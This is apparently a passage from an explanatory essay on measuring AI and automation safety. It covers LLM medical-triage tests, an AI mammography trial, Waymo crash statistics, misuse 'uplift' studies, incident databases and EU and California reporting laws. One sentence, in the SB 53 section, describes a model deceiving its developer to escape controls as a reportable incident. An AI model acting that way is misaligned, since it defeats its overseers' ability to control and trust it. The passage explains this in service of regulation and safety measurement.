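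All three models are now old. Current ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a better score on the same kind of test would not show whether they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found that their measured failures depended partly on the test format, such as whether they had to pick one of four letters without asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that most tests start from a case someone has already described clearly, whereas real patients are often vague or play down their symptoms.

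Medical training doesn't necessarily close the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

AI has done better at reading mammograms, where the task is narrow and the user is a specialist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

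Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Interval cancers are a better guide to whether screening missed something important. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women when screening used AI and 1.76 when it didn't, a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

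The gain in sensitivity looks clearer than the gain in interval cancers partly because of how sensitivity is calculated. Using the detection rates that Sánchez gives, 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it,

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The second figure differs slightly from the published one because of rounding. If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from fewer cancers appearing afterward.

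It is uncertain whether those extra findings help. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining cancers would have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women were overdiagnosed and had treatment they didn't need. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's three published analyses had breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint, so nobody knows how AI affected either.

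The trial was also too small to confirm a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers. By the formula used earlier for trials in long-term dialysis, confirming it would take about 1,900 interval cancers, and the two groups had about 175 in total. A trial would need more than a million women to reach that number. Even so, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presented the 12 percent reduction as established.

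Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 percent. AI met that test, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. The lower workload benefits a health service short of radiologists, even if no woman lives longer as a result.

The trial did not measure one possible harm, which is that doctors lose skill when they rely on AI. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors who had got used to AI found growths called adenomas in 22.4 percent of examinations without it, compared with 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The study only compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. If the loss of skill is real, a clinic would discover it when the software failed or was unavailable.

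### From disengagements to crashes

For years, the best-known safety figure for self-driving cars was the disengagement rate, which is how often a human safety driver took over from the software. California required companies that tested there to report it annually. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *RAND Report Offers Framework for Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (2018), the research organization RAND holds that such measures should be valid, feasible, reliable and impossible to manipulate. Disengagement rates are easy to manipulate. A company could lower its rate by testing on quiet roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the test more dangerous. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu had California's lowest rate, based on six disengagements in about 108,000 miles. The rate also can't be calculated once a car has no safety driver, which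 is when the public most needs to know how safe the car is.

Crashes are much closer to the harm that matters. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compare its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. In a peer-reviewed paper covering 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag.

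Waymo now publishes results by the same methods for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, which works out from the published figures to three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance matters a good deal with so few crashes, but even at the top of the confidence interval, the rate would be about 85 percent below the human one.

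An outside group reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed the crash reports by hand and kept only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles, and 68 percent fewer crashes of all kinds. The reduction in all crashes was 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though on a small sample.

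### Disputes over the comparison

Critics and defenders of robotaxis disagree about whether these figures are enough. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argued that the question was still open and that there were better ways to prevent deadly crashes anyway. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* put Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the rate for human drivers.

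One dispute concerns crashes that people never report. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, and raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68, or 2.56, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74 percent, instead of 82. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments.

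The comparison also depends on which human drivers are included. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo cites an insurance study, conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent-model cars with human drivers. Time of day might also matter, because crash rates are highest late at night, but *Do time of day and day of week matter* found a lower rate of injury crashes for Waymo than for human drivers in every period it examined. These results cover only surface streets in a few cities with little snow.

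Professional drivers would be a tougher standard for Waymo to meet. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo's cars had significantly more crashes with a serious injury or death than New York's for-hire fleet, although they had fewer injury crashes overall. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the finding. Waymo's current figures also make it hard to believe. Waymo has had three such crashes in 271 million miles, so its rate could be significantly higher than the fleet's only if the fleet had fewer than one in roughly 440 million miles. Across all American roads, someone dies about every 91 million miles.

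In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman raises the stronger objection that a software update can introduce a new defect. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because dividing them would leave too few for each. Its record is therefore good evidence of how safe the fleet has been so far, but weaker evidence about next month's software. Similarly, a dialyzer's long record did not protect patients from a fault introduced at the factory.

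### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that Waymo doesn't report a separate rate for them. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the federal road safety agency, puts the American death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles. As with a clean benchmark result, a driverless fleet with no deaths can claim with 95 percent confidence to beat this rate only after enough miles. It must have driven so far that a fleet at the national rate would expect about three deaths, because the chance of then having none is e^(−3), or about 5 percent:

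miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.10 ÷ 100 million) = about 273 million

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made a similar calculation and got 275 million miles. It concluded that companies could never drive that far in tests before putting the cars into service. When Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman estimated that it would need about 20 years without a death. The service then grew so fast that by June 2026 it had driven almost exactly the required distance.

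But the calculation works only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other cars in a crash that killed someone, and Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. One death raises the distance needed to about 430 million miles, and two raise it to about 570 million. Even these distances would only be enough to show that the cars are better than average, not that they are much better. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 80 percent cut in deaths, a study would need about 660 million miles, and for a 20 percent cut it would need about 17 billion.

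The national rate is a rough benchmark, since it includes highways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little. For now, the case that Waymo saves lives depends on serious injuries as a surrogate for deaths. It is a good surrogate, because the same collisions cause both and the cars don't speed or drive drunk. Still, a rare software failure at high speed could add deaths without noticeably changing the number of injuries.

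### Measuring what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm

Misuse is harder to count than crashes, because most of it is hidden and the worst kinds have rarely or never happened. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring how much a model increases what a person could do. They would compare people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The main result is a ratio they call uplift:

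uplift = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A value of 1 means the model adds nothing. Researchers can't ethically have volunteers carry out an attack, so the tasks have to be harmless but require similar skills.

The Oxford medical trial had the same three-way design, and it shows why Vaccaro and colleagues want people in the test. A model that identified conditions in 94.9 percent of cases had an uplift below 1 on that task. A dangerous answer on a benchmark might likewise be of little use to someone who can't apply it. It would be unwise to count on this, though, because a determined attacker can practice for months, unlike members of the public in a trial. Under the proposal, researchers would therefore test people with training and good software tools.

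A ratio can also mislead because it leaves out the starting rate. Uplift is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 10 to 50 percent or from 0.1 to 0.5 percent, though the first would usually be far more alarming. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small study, an infinite ratio could easily be due to chance. If 5 percent of people can do a task unaided, a group of 20 will include no one who can about 36 percent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues do ask for much larger studies than companies have usually run, with a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a concern.

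They also suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, because human trials take months, and running trials only as spot checks or when a forecast is worrying. This makes the benchmark a surrogate again, and checking it would require both benchmark scores and measured uplift for many models. Their suggested standard for a harmless stand-in task is also lenient, since the task would only have to predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25. Buyse and Molenberghs' group thought 0.69 too low for a surrogate in eye disease.

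Even a perfect measure of uplift would not measure harm, because the number of attacks depends not only on people's ability but also on how many want to attack and what stops them.

### What incident databases can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. The OECD, an organization of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news articles for incidents.

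That increase is not evidence that AI became more dangerous. The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that get reported

OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If use of AI in general also tripled, incident reports per user fell by almost half. That isn't evidence that AI became safer, because ChatGPT is only one product, users may do more with it each week, and the share of harms that reach the news is unknown. That share could rise as journalists take an interest or fall as AI failures stop being novel. The number of reported incidents can therefore go up while harm per use goes down, or the reverse.

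American companies must report driverless crashes to the government but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS, only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily, so it is impossible to calculate how often the other companies' cars crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This can show which types make up an unusually large share of crashes, but not whether they happen more or less often.

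Incident reports are better at revealing unexpected kinds of harm. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American system for reporting vaccine side effects. It helped to show that Covid-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart muscle, most often in boys aged 12 to 17, and health authorities changed their advice on doses. Reports from clinics also revealed the clusters of deaths on Althane dialyzers. In both cases investigators could find out how many people had received the product, which is rarely possible for an AI model.

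The American dialysis registry avoids most of these problems. Clinics must file a form for nearly every patient who starts treatment for kidney failure, and another when a patient dies. The registry therefore has the number of people at risk and the number of deaths, including deaths that attracted no attention, and can calculate a death rate for any year. Even so, it could not establish whether membranes caused the differences in survival.

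Nothing similar exists for AI. Developers have detailed records of use but seldom learn what happened to the user afterward. Hospitals, banks and the police see the injuries and losses but often don't know whether a model was involved, or which one. Joining these records would raise serious privacy problems, though researchers could start with a narrow area, such as chatbots that hospitals provide to their own patients.

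### Incident-reporting laws in the EU and California

Two laws now oblige developers to report some incidents. The first is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The Commission has been able to enforce the duty with fines since August 2026. A separate article of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules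 for them until December 2027 or later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

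Most everyday harm falls below California's threshold. A chatbot that gives thousands of people slightly worse medical advice would probably never produce a reportable incident there. Under the EU's broader definition, someone would first have to connect a particular injury to the model. Neither law requires an incident report to state how many people used the model or how often. California's office must publish anonymized summaries every year starting in 2027, so the public may soon have an official count of critical incidents, but no rate of incidents per use.
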